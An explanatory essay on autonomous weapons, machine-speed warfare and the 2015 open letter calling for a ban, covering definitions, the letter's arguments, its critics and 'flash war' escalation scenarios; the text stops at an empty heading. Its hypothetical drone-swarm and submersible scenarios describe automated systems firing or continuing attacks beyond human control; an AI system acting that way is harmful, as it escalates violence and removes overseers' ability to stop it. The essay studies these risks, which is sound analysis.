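# Machine-speed warfare, escalation risk and the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons

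## Autonomous weapons, decision time and escalation

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are decades old, such as the ships' guns that find and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Autonomous weapons can act in seconds or less, while commanders and governments need minutes, hours or days to decide. "Machine speed" means a pace of action and reaction too fast for a person to approve or stop each step. Some strategists fear that at this pace an error or a small clash could grow into a larger war. Their extreme case is a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate the conflict before people can intervene.

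In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter in which researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter's case rested on the risk of an arms race and the spread of cheap weapons, and did not include the speed of warfare. The two arguments are often made together, and distinguishing them requires some defined terms.

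### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and fires on targets without further human input, whatever its form or sophistication. A crude gun turret can qualify, but a drone whose remote operator picks the target and fires does not. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Campaigners for a ban use much the same definition, as did the 2015 letter. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), for example, describes weapons that act on "sensor processing rather than human input".

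Homing weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. Germany's Zaunkönig torpedo, used in the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue that the torpedo did not select its target, because the submarine's crew had already chosen the ship and the seeker only corrected their aim. They call a weapon autonomous when no human has decided on the specific target. Under a broader definition that included the torpedo, autonomous weapons would date back to the Second World War.

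Governments argue over the wording in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's expert group, covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Delegates disagreed over the word "identify". An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a disarmament group's record of the talks, lists the choice of functions among the week's most debated issues. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records the word's return. The word matters because each added function narrows the range of weapons covered. With "identify" included, the text does not cover a weapon if a person identifies the target and software does the rest.

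Setting limits on a weapon in advance does not stop it from counting as autonomous. At the expert group's session of August and September 2026, the chair explained that a system still counts if it picks its own targets within a given category, according to the United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to keep this characterization as broad as it is now, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls it "workable and principled".

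In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) call existing defensive guns "automatic" and reserve "autonomous" for systems that will operate without supervision for long periods in open, unpredictable surroundings, though they admit a considerable grey area. By this narrower definition, autonomous weapons did not yet exist in 2017, but a wider one includes the defensive guns that ships had carried for decades. The wider definition is better for a question about speed, because human reaction time first became a problem with those guns.

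### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine starts attacks itself and a person can only stop them. With a human out of the loop, the weapon operates without human involvement after activation.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American and British warships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that once the crew have switched it to automatic, it detects, tracks and engages missiles without immediate human supervision, and can reportedly track six at once. The sailors can still halt it, which puts them "on the loop", but how much this helps depends on how many seconds they have to act. Scharre and Horowitz concede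 that supervisors of such systems may be too late to prevent a wrong shot and may only be able to stop later ones.

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, links radars, computers and missiles. In its "auto-special" mode it fires at anything it has classed as a hostile aircraft or missile unless the crew abort, according to Klare's (2018) review of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) reports that commanders reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. An officer can therefore switch a warship's system into or out of autonomous operation by changing a setting, without any change in hardware.

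A weapon can be fully autonomous without working at machine speed. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches a wide area without human supervision and dives into any radar it detects that fits its criteria. From its range of 500 km and top speed of 185 km/h, Scharre and Horowitz calculate that it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. HARM, an American anti-radar missile that a crew must fire at a known radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy is the more autonomous of the two but also the slower, and its users gain hours of unattended searching rather than a saving of seconds.

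*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the idea of a human "in the loop" has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, prefers to ask which tasks the person and the computer each perform, since the division can change during a mission. These criticisms have merit. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range is in the loop, yet a computer has supplied nearly everything the pilot knows about the target. People in that position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This concern has led to demands for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must understand a weapon's use of force, direct it and be able to stop it. American policy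 does not require a human in the loop, despite a common belief that it does, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has five steps: detect, identify, decide, fire and assess. Automation shortens some of them far more than others.

Machines have detected targets since the invention of radar, and automation mostly increases the number they can track. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300. Identification is quick when the criteria are crude. The Phalanx's computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship and how fast it is moving, and the gun will not engage anything outside a set range of speeds. These checks do not establish who is attacking or whether the attack is intentional.

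Autonomy saves the most time at the decision, where a person has to look at a display, understand it and act. When a human controls a distant system, Altmann and Sauer expect communication delays of up to a few seconds and a few minutes of thought. Software that already has authority to fire needs almost no time at this step. It cannot shorten the flight time of the shell or interceptor.

A radar can show within moments that the incoming object has gone, but a government wants to know who launched it, on whose orders, and whether the launch was a mistake, which may take days to find out.

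SIPRI's findings give some idea of how far armed forces had handed over the decision to attack by 2017. Of the 154 systems it found that automate at least part of targeting, 50 only advise a person, who decides whether to attack, and 49 could engage without a human operator's direct involvement. For another 31, public sources did not make the human role clear.

### A missile over the horizon

The reason for handing it over is easiest to see at sea. Radar waves travel almost straight, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The atmosphere bends the waves slightly, and a standard approximation allows for that:

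distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres.

A radar 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 m from at most 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or a little under 28 km, away. A missile at 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one at 900 m/s covers it in about 31.

Those figures give the time from the first possible sighting to impact, and the whole defence must happen within it. If the crew take 20 seconds to agree that the blip is a missile and approve a shot, the slower missile comes 6 km closer and leaves them over a minute, while the faster one comes 18 km closer and leaves them less than 11 seconds. British Rapier air-defence batteries, on SIPRI's figures, took 6 seconds from detection to launch. If launching takes another 6 seconds here, the faster missile is about 4 km away when the interceptor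 leaves the rail. Using a taller mast to double the radar's height to 40 m adds only about nine seconds of warning, or slightly less, against the faster missile. If four missiles arrive together, the crew must approve four shots in the same half-minute.

Automatic air defences did not need artificial intelligence in the modern sense. A radar measures distance and speed, a simple computer predicts a path, and an object flying at a warship just above the waves at the speed of sound is unlikely to be civilian. Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT built the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and SIPRI judges that the operating principle has not changed since. According to SIPRI, at least 89 countries had automatic air defences in 2017. Scharre and Horowitz had counted at least 30 in 2015, but they included only defences with a human-supervised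 autonomous mode, while SIPRI also included semi-automatic systems.

Tanks pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Active protection systems, which shoot down anti-tank rockets a few metres from the vehicle, have been in service since 1978. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. Nobody can approve or supervise a shot in that time, so the crew's only real decision is whether to switch the system on.

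Mistakes involving two of these defences, Aegis and the land-based Patriot, have caused unintended deaths. But these systems protect only a ship, a base or a vehicle, and people are close enough to shut them down.

### Engagement time and political decision time

Engagement time is the time from detecting a target to attacking it. Political decision time is the time leaders have to learn what happened, consult and choose a response. The 31 seconds in the missile example are all engagement time, and national leaders had no part in them even before automation. Once the missile has been shot down, the government can still take hours or days to choose a response. With the ship afloat and the crew alive, it is probably under less pressure to retaliate than if the defensive system had waited for permission to fire and the missile had hit.

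Suppose, though, that the ship's computers also fire at whoever launched the missile. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced defensive systems already target the source of incoming fire. The return fire kills people on the other side, whose automated systems may respond in turn, and a battle is under way by the time the news reaches either capital. The leaders can in principle still stop it, but they will be deciding with less information than they need, amid greater anger, and perhaps when they are about to lose forces.

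Leys expects political leaders to keep making the strategic decisions, but to rely on information and options from commanders who work alongside machines. If those commanders have to act within seconds, some options may be gone before anyone can present them to the leaders.

Nuclear planners have long had little time for political decisions, but during the Cold War they had enough to recheck an alarm. Altmann and Sauer put warning times in that period at 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles and several hours for bombers and cruise missiles. The dispute over machine-speed war is about whether shortening engagement time also shortens political decision time. It plainly can, but whether it usually would depends on what the machines are permitted to shoot at and how much damage they can do before someone stops them.

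### Escalation and stability

Escalation is a move from peace to war, or to a higher level of violence in a war already under way. It is deliberate when a state acts knowing that the war will widen, as when a government bombs its enemy's ports to force a settlement. It is inadvertent when a state intends the act but does not foresee its effect. For example, a navy may sink a submarine as an ordinary target, but the enemy kept nuclear missiles aboard and takes the sinking for the start of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act, as when a faulty sensor leads a coastal battery to shoot down a neighbour's patrol aircraft.

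Autonomous weapons make accidental and inadvertent escalation harder to separate. Altmann and Sauer imagine rival drone swarms deployed close together in a crisis, where one swarm's control software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. The commander meant to activate the swarm but not to fire. A better sensor would help if the sensor was at fault, but not if every component worked as designed and the opponent misread a defensive manoeuvre as an attack.

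Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Two air forces that keep their aircraft in hardened shelters are in a more stable position than two that park them in the open, where whoever attacks first can destroy the other's aircraft on the ground. Between nuclear powers, stability depends largely on second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, such as missile submarines hidden at sea. It also depends on decision time. In a 1985 definition quoted by Altmann and Sauer, the US Office of Technology Assessment called weapons destabilizing if they add to the incentive to attack, particularly to attack quickly, before there is time to collect reliable information.

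Arms-race stability means that one side's new weapons do not lead the other to build more. It fails when, for example, one state fields a drone swarm, its rival fields a larger one, and the first state then enlarges its own.

The 2015 letter's warning is about arms-race stability, while the fear of a flash war is about crisis stability. A policy could improve one without changing the other. Two states might, for example, agree to cap their numbers of autonomous weapons but still let every one of them operate automatically. But the Cold War suggests that each kind of stability can affect the other. The arms race produced missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. One missile could then destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which made striking first look more attractive. Fear of a first strike also contributed to the arms race, as Altmann and Sauer observe, by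 giving the nuclear powers a motive to put missiles on submarines.

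## What the 2015 open letter said

According to the American public broadcaster GBH (2015), the open letter was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013 asking him to support a campaign against "killer robots". He suggested starting with a code of conduct under which computer scientists would not design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

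In April 2015 Russell addressed a CCW meeting in Geneva as an expert. He compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program, whose programmers write the code and press the start button but do not choose the moves. Campaigners had been saying that such weapons might arrive in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". He doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. Software could make a lethal machine far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a soldier with a gun. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and he speculated that a shipping container might hold a million of them. The talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. AI researchers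 who supported a treaty decided that presentations were not enough.

Russell was one of the letter's main authors. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of artificial intelligence, helped to organise it and dealt with the press. The Future of Life Institute hosted the text and verified the signatures, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, handled the administration. Russell and Walsh presented the letter in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's leading conferences. The letter is officially dated 28 July 2015, but the press embargo ended on the afternoon of 27 July in the Americas, and some articles carry that date. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that he hoped to "help move the UN talks along". The CCW's members were due to decide in November whether to continue those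 talks.

### Who signed, and when

The press focused on Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, none of whom was an AI researcher, but the specialists who signed matter more for the letter's claims about technology. They included at least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed with 21 of his laboratory's engineers, developers and scientists, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). In Motherboard's *Thousands of scientists say we need a global ban on autonomous weapons*, Tegmark said that people had argued about these weapons for years and that the experts building the technology were now speaking up.

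The number of signatories grew quickly, so any count needs a date. On 27 July, the eve of the launch, Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported just over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 people from other fields. Two days later, Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others by 15 January 2016. Russell's 2022 essay gives 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and the institute's page showed a total of 34,378 signatures in May 2026. From the second day onwards, roughly one in seven signatories was a researcher.

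### The argument, premise by premise

The letter is only four paragraphs long, and its full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) page. Much of the reasoning is compressed into single sentences, and Russell and Walsh explained it more fully elsewhere.

The signatories began by arguing that armed forces could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", in practice if not legally. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria. Russell argued that this was feasible because all the components existed by 2015. Small aircraft were on sale, the software in self-driving cars could track people in video, and robots could map the inside of a building. He thought a weapon would be easier to design than a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes, whereas an army could accept a weapon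 that works 80% of the time and send three. If their failures are independent, all three fail less than 1% of the time. He also said on American public radio, in WJCT's *Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter* (2015), that sentry robots on the Korean border could already track and kill a person two miles away, and that flipping a switch would let them do so without human permission.

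The letter's best-known claim is a conditional prediction of an arms race. The signatories wrote that a global race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power "pushes ahead" with AI weapons. They said the "key question for humanity" was whether to start a race or prevent one. They could hardly have predicted a race unconditionally, since a treaty would be pointless if the race were coming regardless. On their reasoning, one power's programme is enough to set off the others, so a ban that stopped every power's programme would prevent the race.

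The letter does not explain why one programme would set off the others. Russell gave a reason on the radio when he said that under a treaty, countries would not have to worry about others gaining a strategic advantage. Presumably, that worry would drive them to build without a treaty. The letter also does not specify what counts as pushing ahead or how much building amounts to a race, so its forecast is harder to test than its confident wording suggests.

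The signatories also concluded that, because autonomous weapons need no scarce materials, every significant military power would be able to mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Nuclear weapons have stayed in few hands partly because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make and inspectors can look for. There is no such bottleneck for an armed quadcopter, which needs motors, a camera, a processor and a little explosive.

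The signatories thought that once the weapons were mass-produced, it would be only a matter of time before they reached the black market and then terrorists, dictators who wanted tighter control of their people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The comparison with the Kalashnikov is as much about this kind of use as about price. Russell told Business Insider that warlords and guerrillas use the rifle to terrorize populations and that governments use it to oppress their own people.

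Autonomy would let one person release a thousand weapons, since none of them needs an operator, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. Russell has called autonomous weapons "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction" for this reason. The letter does not make this point about scale. It would have been stronger if it had, because cheapness alone does not distinguish an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one.

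Not all signatories shared the fear of small groups. Mark Gubrud, who taught peace and war studies at the University of North Carolina, told Communications of the ACM that the main threat was a stockpile held by the superpowers. He dismissed the idea that autonomy would let North Korea defeat the United States. He thought the danger of the arms race was a new Cold War, which is closer to the strategists' worries than the Kalashnikov comparison is.

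The letter's remaining premise is that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so, provoking a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. According to Communications of the ACM, Russell had told the Geneva meeting in April that the prospect of autonomous weapons was already damaging the field's reputation. He said on the radio that it would not take many videos of a flying robot chasing and killing someone to turn people against AI and robots in general. This concern gives researchers a reason to want a ban even if they doubt the forecasts about warlords, but it gives defence ministries almost no reason to want one.

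### What the ban would leave out

The signatories ended by calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and each part of that phrase exempts some weapons. The letter's definition of "autonomous" excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all targeting decisions. "Offensive" excludes defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun. "Beyond meaningful human control" exempts any weapon that is under such control, a disputed standard. The signatories did not object to all military AI. They wrote that it could make battlefields safer without new tools for killing, and mine-clearing robots are an obvious example.

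Russell and Walsh exempted defensive systems on different grounds. Walsh judged a weapon by its purpose, writing that the organisers had "nothing against defensive weapons". Russell judged it by its target, and set anti-missile systems aside because they destroy missiles and do not kill people. Both tests exempt the Phalanx when it fires at a missile, but they differ on Aegis, whose automatic mode can also fire at aircraft with crews aboard. Walsh's test would exempt Aegis as defensive, and Russell's would not. The Korean sentry gun is even harder to classify. Both men cited it as a machine that can kill on its own, yet it guards a border, and its owners would surely call it defensive. Armed quadcopters are also difficult to classify by purpose, because they can patrol a trench as easily as attack one.

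The letter does not define "offensive". Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the organisers were deliberately imprecise about autonomy to leave diplomats room to bargain. Russell added that signing the letter did not bind anyone. He said a researcher could consistently argue for a ban and still build AI weapons to defend a country against an unprovoked attack with such weapons. This looseness is sensible in a petition that needs thousands of supporters, but it means the signatures do not show agreement on which weapons a treaty should prohibit.

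These exemptions also limit how much the ban could reduce machine-speed warfare, since a treaty on the letter's terms would not restrict automatic defensive guns.

### Objections and replies

Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, objected within days. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him at length. He thought nobody could prevent armed robots from existing, and according to Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, he also thought a ban would mean nothing to the people who wanted to build them. The letter's own premises support his objection. If the weapons need no scarce materials and the technology for armed quadcopters is "practically on the shelves of hardware stores", as Walsh put it, inspectors have very little to look for.

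Ackerman also made a moral argument. Soldiers follow rules of engagement, which depend on questions such as whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it at you or has fired it. He argued that sensors can answer such questions, so a robot might one day identify enemies as well as a human or better. He compared this to self-driving cars, saying that a car only 5% more likely to keep you safe is still worth having. If armed robots could reduce casualties, he asked, were people not obliged to develop them? Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, similarly argued in an article listed by Georgia Tech (2015) that an outright ban was premature because such systems might do less harm to civilians and property than human soldiers do.

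Russell replied that even if engineers made the machines more accurate than soldiers, an arms race would put millions of them on sale to anyone who wanted them. His later essay argues that the case for accuracy assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now, and that civilian deaths could rise if other parties use them more often or for other ends. If a robot halved the number of civilians killed per attack but its low price tripled the number of attacks, civilian deaths would rise by half. Greater accuracy would reduce deaths per attack, which Ackerman and Arkin were discussing, but it would not settle the signatories' concern about how many attacks there would be and who would carry them out.

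The claim that a ban cannot work is more damaging. Walsh answered it by pointing to the treaty against blinding laser weapons, saying that no arms company in the world has sold them since. A ban could keep arms manufacturers from mass-producing autonomous weapons even if it didn't stop every determined builder, and the Kalashnikov scenario starts with mass production. A ban would do much less against a militia that buys commercial drones and adds the explosive itself.

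Another objector, the robotics researcher Jai Galliott, had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots but called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, argued that no robot kills without human intervention, since engineers build it and commanders decide to use it. He also said that weapons fitting the letter's definition had protected Australian warships for years without anyone objecting. They operate far out at sea against fast incoming objects, with almost no risk to civilians. If that is why people accept them, then where and how a force uses a weapon matters more than whether it is autonomous, and existing law already covers use. He added that bans fail because "bad guys" ignore them, citing people who have lost legs to recently laid mines. He suspected that the signatories were really afraid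 of sentient machines.

Walsh replied to Galliott in The Conversation about two weeks later. He wrote that the letter contained nothing about sentience and that the Korean sentry could kill without human intervention. The two meant different things by human involvement: Galliott was referring to the people who make and deploy a weapon, and Walsh to approval of the particular attack. Walsh set aside the ships' guns as defensive. He added that a ban can cover weapons that already exist, as the treaty against anti-personnel mines did, and that 46 million mines had since been destroyed. He argued that stigma limits the use of banned weapons even where states breach the ban. His main objection was that Galliott never described where an arms race would end.

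Galliott's argument about the ships' guns holds up best in this exchange. The letter's definition covers them, and only the undefined word "offensive" exempts them from the proposed ban. But his remark about "bad guys" is also an objection to his own remedy, because a warlord who ignores a ban will also ignore rules about when to switch a weapon on.

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), two French researchers in computing and aerospace and an American philosopher, gave a more detailed critique in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, going through the letter almost line by line. They traced its definition to a 2012 Pentagon directive and showed that the letter uses a shortened version. The full version has the words "once activated" and expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override. They also pointed out that the letter uses "AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon"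 interchangeably, although software that plans a missile's route is AI but does not make the missile autonomous.

Ganascia and colleagues doubted that such weapons were feasible within years. They argued that if people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, nobody can train a machine to do so from the same pictures. This is a strong argument against the claim that robots will obey the laws of war, but a weaker one against the letter, which warned of users with no interest in those laws. Ganascia and colleagues themselves suspected that people who fight "dirty wars" care little for precision. Such people could use a crude weapon, which is feasible much sooner. The doubts apply most to one item on the letter's list, the selective killing of an ethnic group, because it requires a machine to recognise who belongs to the group.

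Ganascia and colleagues also found a tension between two of the letter's central claims. If only a major military power can start the race, development must be expensive, and expensive weapons do not spread like Kalashnikovs. Nuclear weapons set off an arms race, yet few states acquired them. Much of this tension disappears over time, as the critics partly concede, because a design that costs billions to develop can be cheap to copy, particularly when most of it is software. They add that civilian technology companies are now ahead of military industry. This is a bigger problem for the letter than the supposed contradiction, because if the essential parts come from the civilian market, cheap autonomous weapons could spread without any great power pushing ahead, and a ban on military programmes would not stop them.

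The critics were partly right about the history. German and French chemists developed the poison gases of the First World War, and physicists built the atomic bomb. The critics said public horror at the use of gas led to the ban on it. The signatories had claimed only that most chemists and biologists now have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against them. That claim is compatible with the history, but the history makes scientists look less like the cause of the bans. The critics' account of policy is less reliable. They described the 2012 directive as a ten-year moratorium on autonomous weapons and concluded that "there is a ban", but American policy does not require a human in the loop.

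### Speed, and the founders' letter of 2017

Hardly any of this argument was about speed. The closest it comes is a remark that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties and so lowers "the threshold for going to battle". The idea is that governments go to war more readily when their own people are not at risk. That decision can take months, and the same reasoning applies to slow, remote-controlled robots. The signatories mention it only as one of many existing arguments, alongside one for the other side, before turning to the arms race. Their phrase "destabilizing nations" refers to something terrorists or hostile states might do with the weapons, not to crisis stability.

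Some of the letter's signatories knew of the risk of automated escalation. Russell lists among the common objections to autonomous weapons that a false alarm could lead to "real, automated retaliation", and says that military planners already take this seriously. George Dvorsky, who had signed the letter, discussed speed in his reply to Ackerman for Gizmodo, the same week the letter appeared. He imagined rival AI systems trying to outwit each other "at speeds and levels of complexity beyond human comprehension and control", and wrote that this was exactly what the signatories wanted to avoid. Nothing in the letter supports that claim. He was also thinking of machines more intelligent than people, whereas a flash war would need only simple software with permission to fire.

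Speed became part of the signatories' case two years later, in a second letter, this time from the founders of robotics and AI companies. Walsh released it in August 2017 at the opening of the same conference, in Melbourne. According to the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders from 26 countries signed it, including Musk, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The CCW's members had agreed in December 2016 to begin formal talks. The first meeting was due on 21 August, but the organisers had to cancel it because a few states had not paid their contributions.

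The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), signed by company founders, warns that autonomous weapons would allow war on a greater scale than ever and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". It also warns about hackers, whom the 2015 letter does not mention, and asks governments to prevent an arms race and avoid the weapons' "destabilizing effects". The press release presented the 2017 letter as a call for a ban, but the letter does not use that word and instead asks states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

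The founders mentioned speed in half a sentence and did not explain how faster fighting would turn into a larger war. In the press release, Bengio said that AI in autonomous weapons would probably lead to "a very dangerous escalation", but he did not explain how.

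## The case that machine speed makes escalation harder to stop

*Speed Kills* (2016), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer, supplied the explanation that the founders' letter left out sixteen months later. It described how two swarms of drones could start a war that neither side wanted. Altmann and Sauer gave the full argument in 2017. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls such an event a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" in which trading programs have sent share prices tumbling within minutes. Regulators can halt trading in a share if its price moves too quickly, but Scharre warned in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that battlefields have no such circuit breakers.

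Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, took up the question in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article in the Journal of Strategic Studies. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he examined two features of autonomous weapons, which may act faster and may leave people with less control over battlefield choices. A weapon can have one feature without the other, and a slow weapon is still dangerous if nobody can recall it.

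### A crisis between two swarms

The following crisis is an illustration. Its outline is Altmann and Sauer's, and the details are fictional.

In a hypothetical dispute over a strait, two states each keep a swarm of a hundred armed drones over the water, within a few kilometres of each other. The number is plausible, since the Pentagon announced a test with a swarm of 103 very small drones in October 2016. Altmann and Sauer note that at close range, a coordinated attack by one swarm could wipe out the other in the flight time of a missile, a matter of seconds. A swarm that needed human permission to shoot back would be destroyed before permission came. Both governments therefore authorise their software to fire as soon as it detects an attack. They decide this calmly, days in advance, and each regards it as a defensive measure.

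In a hypothetical case, a drone swerves to avoid a collision, and its neighbours turn with it to keep formation. The opposing software classifies the turn as the start of an attack. An officer might have remembered a similar turn the day before and waited. The software has a split second to evade or to fire its weapons before it loses them, and it fires. Altmann and Sauer list sudden moves, simple malfunctions and misread sensor data among the possible triggers of escalation.

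After the first shot, the software on both sides is working correctly. The other swarm really is under attack, so it fires back as designed, and the first swarm returns fire in the same way. Better sensors might have prevented the first shot, but they only make the later ones more accurate. Some of the shots hit the frigate that launched half the drones. Two minutes after the swerve, most of the drones are gone and the frigate is burning with its crew aboard.

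The first reports reach the two capitals fifteen minutes later. One government hears that the enemy opened fire without provocation and hit a frigate, while the other hears that its swarm beat off an attack. Neither report mentions a swerve, and the drones that recorded it are at the bottom of the strait. Leys imagines a similar clash between an American unmanned aircraft and a Chinese air-defence system. Both machines are lost, and nobody can recover the logs that would show why either acted as it did. Each side then accuses the other of starting the conflict.

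Uncertainty about the cause can also help prevent escalation. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet with politicians aboard, and Moscow says its automatic targeting may have malfunctioned. Nobody can check the claim, but Washington can accept it as a reason not to go to war for its ally. This only works if the government wants to avoid war, and Leys concedes that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible even for an accident.

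Even if both governments want to stop, each has to halt its own forces and convince the enemy that it has done so. Human commanders can signal this by attacking less. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird argues that software written to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to such a lull by attacking harder. It might also treat a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent attack.

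Orders to stop may not reach some forces at all. In Leys's Chinese scenario, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and then both sides destroy each other's communications satellites. Two weeks later, during a ceasefire, a submersible that has received no word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the talks. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, raise a related problem with Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo that would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, so a war could in principle end while it was still on its way. Both dangers come from lost control rather than machine speed, and a radio link that survived the fighting would reduce them more than a slower weapon would.

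### Why testing and supervision may fail

An air force can test its own swarm in advance, but the outcome of a clash also depends on the enemy's software, which it does not have. Scharre points out in his 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, and that an enemy who can predict how a system behaves can exploit it. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons will always be somewhat unpredictable, because a perfectly predictable one would lose to a more adaptable rival. He does not expect experience to solve the problem, because both sides will keep replacing their software, so lessons from one encounter may not apply to the next.

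A commander may not be able to predict what even his own side's system will do. Leys's example is AlphaGo, which beat the world's best human player of the board game Go in 2017. When it played against itself, it developed strategies that experts described as coming "from an alternate dimension". A swarm with similar software could adopt a plan that involves shooting first, even if the software had no fault and its commander had not foreseen the plan. This worry does not apply to a Phalanx gun, which follows fixed rules.

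In his account of supervision, Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. Perrow called a system "tightly coupled" when a failure in one part passes to the next before anyone can contain it. Loose coupling gives people time to work out what has gone wrong, bend a rule or improvise, but Scharre writes that the people nominally in charge of a tightly coupled system may be "merely along for the ride". Two rival swarms become tightly coupled once each fires in response to the other, even though nobody designed them as one system.

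Copies of the same software also tend to fail in the same way. Officers in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make an identical mistake at once, but a fleet of drones running the same program could. Scharre is mainly concerned with how many people the fleet might kill, including its own side's troops. Such failures could also escalate a conflict, because a dozen simultaneous malfunctions along a border would look very much like a coordinated attack to an opponent.

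War has no referee to call "time out", as Scharre puts it, so armed forces would have to build their own circuit breakers into their weapons. A state that did so alone would risk its weapons stopping while the enemy's kept firing.

Altmann and Sauer answer the charge that all this is theoretical with an example from bookselling. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were using software to price an out-of-print biology textbook, and each program reacted to the other's price. Within weeks the book cost $23.7 million. No harm was done, because nobody bought it and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. The example supports Altmann and Sauer's claim that automatic reactions can get out of control. But speed cannot have been the cause, since the price took weeks to climb. The two programs' pricing rules drove it up, and it kept rising because nobody was watching.

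### How far a spiral runs

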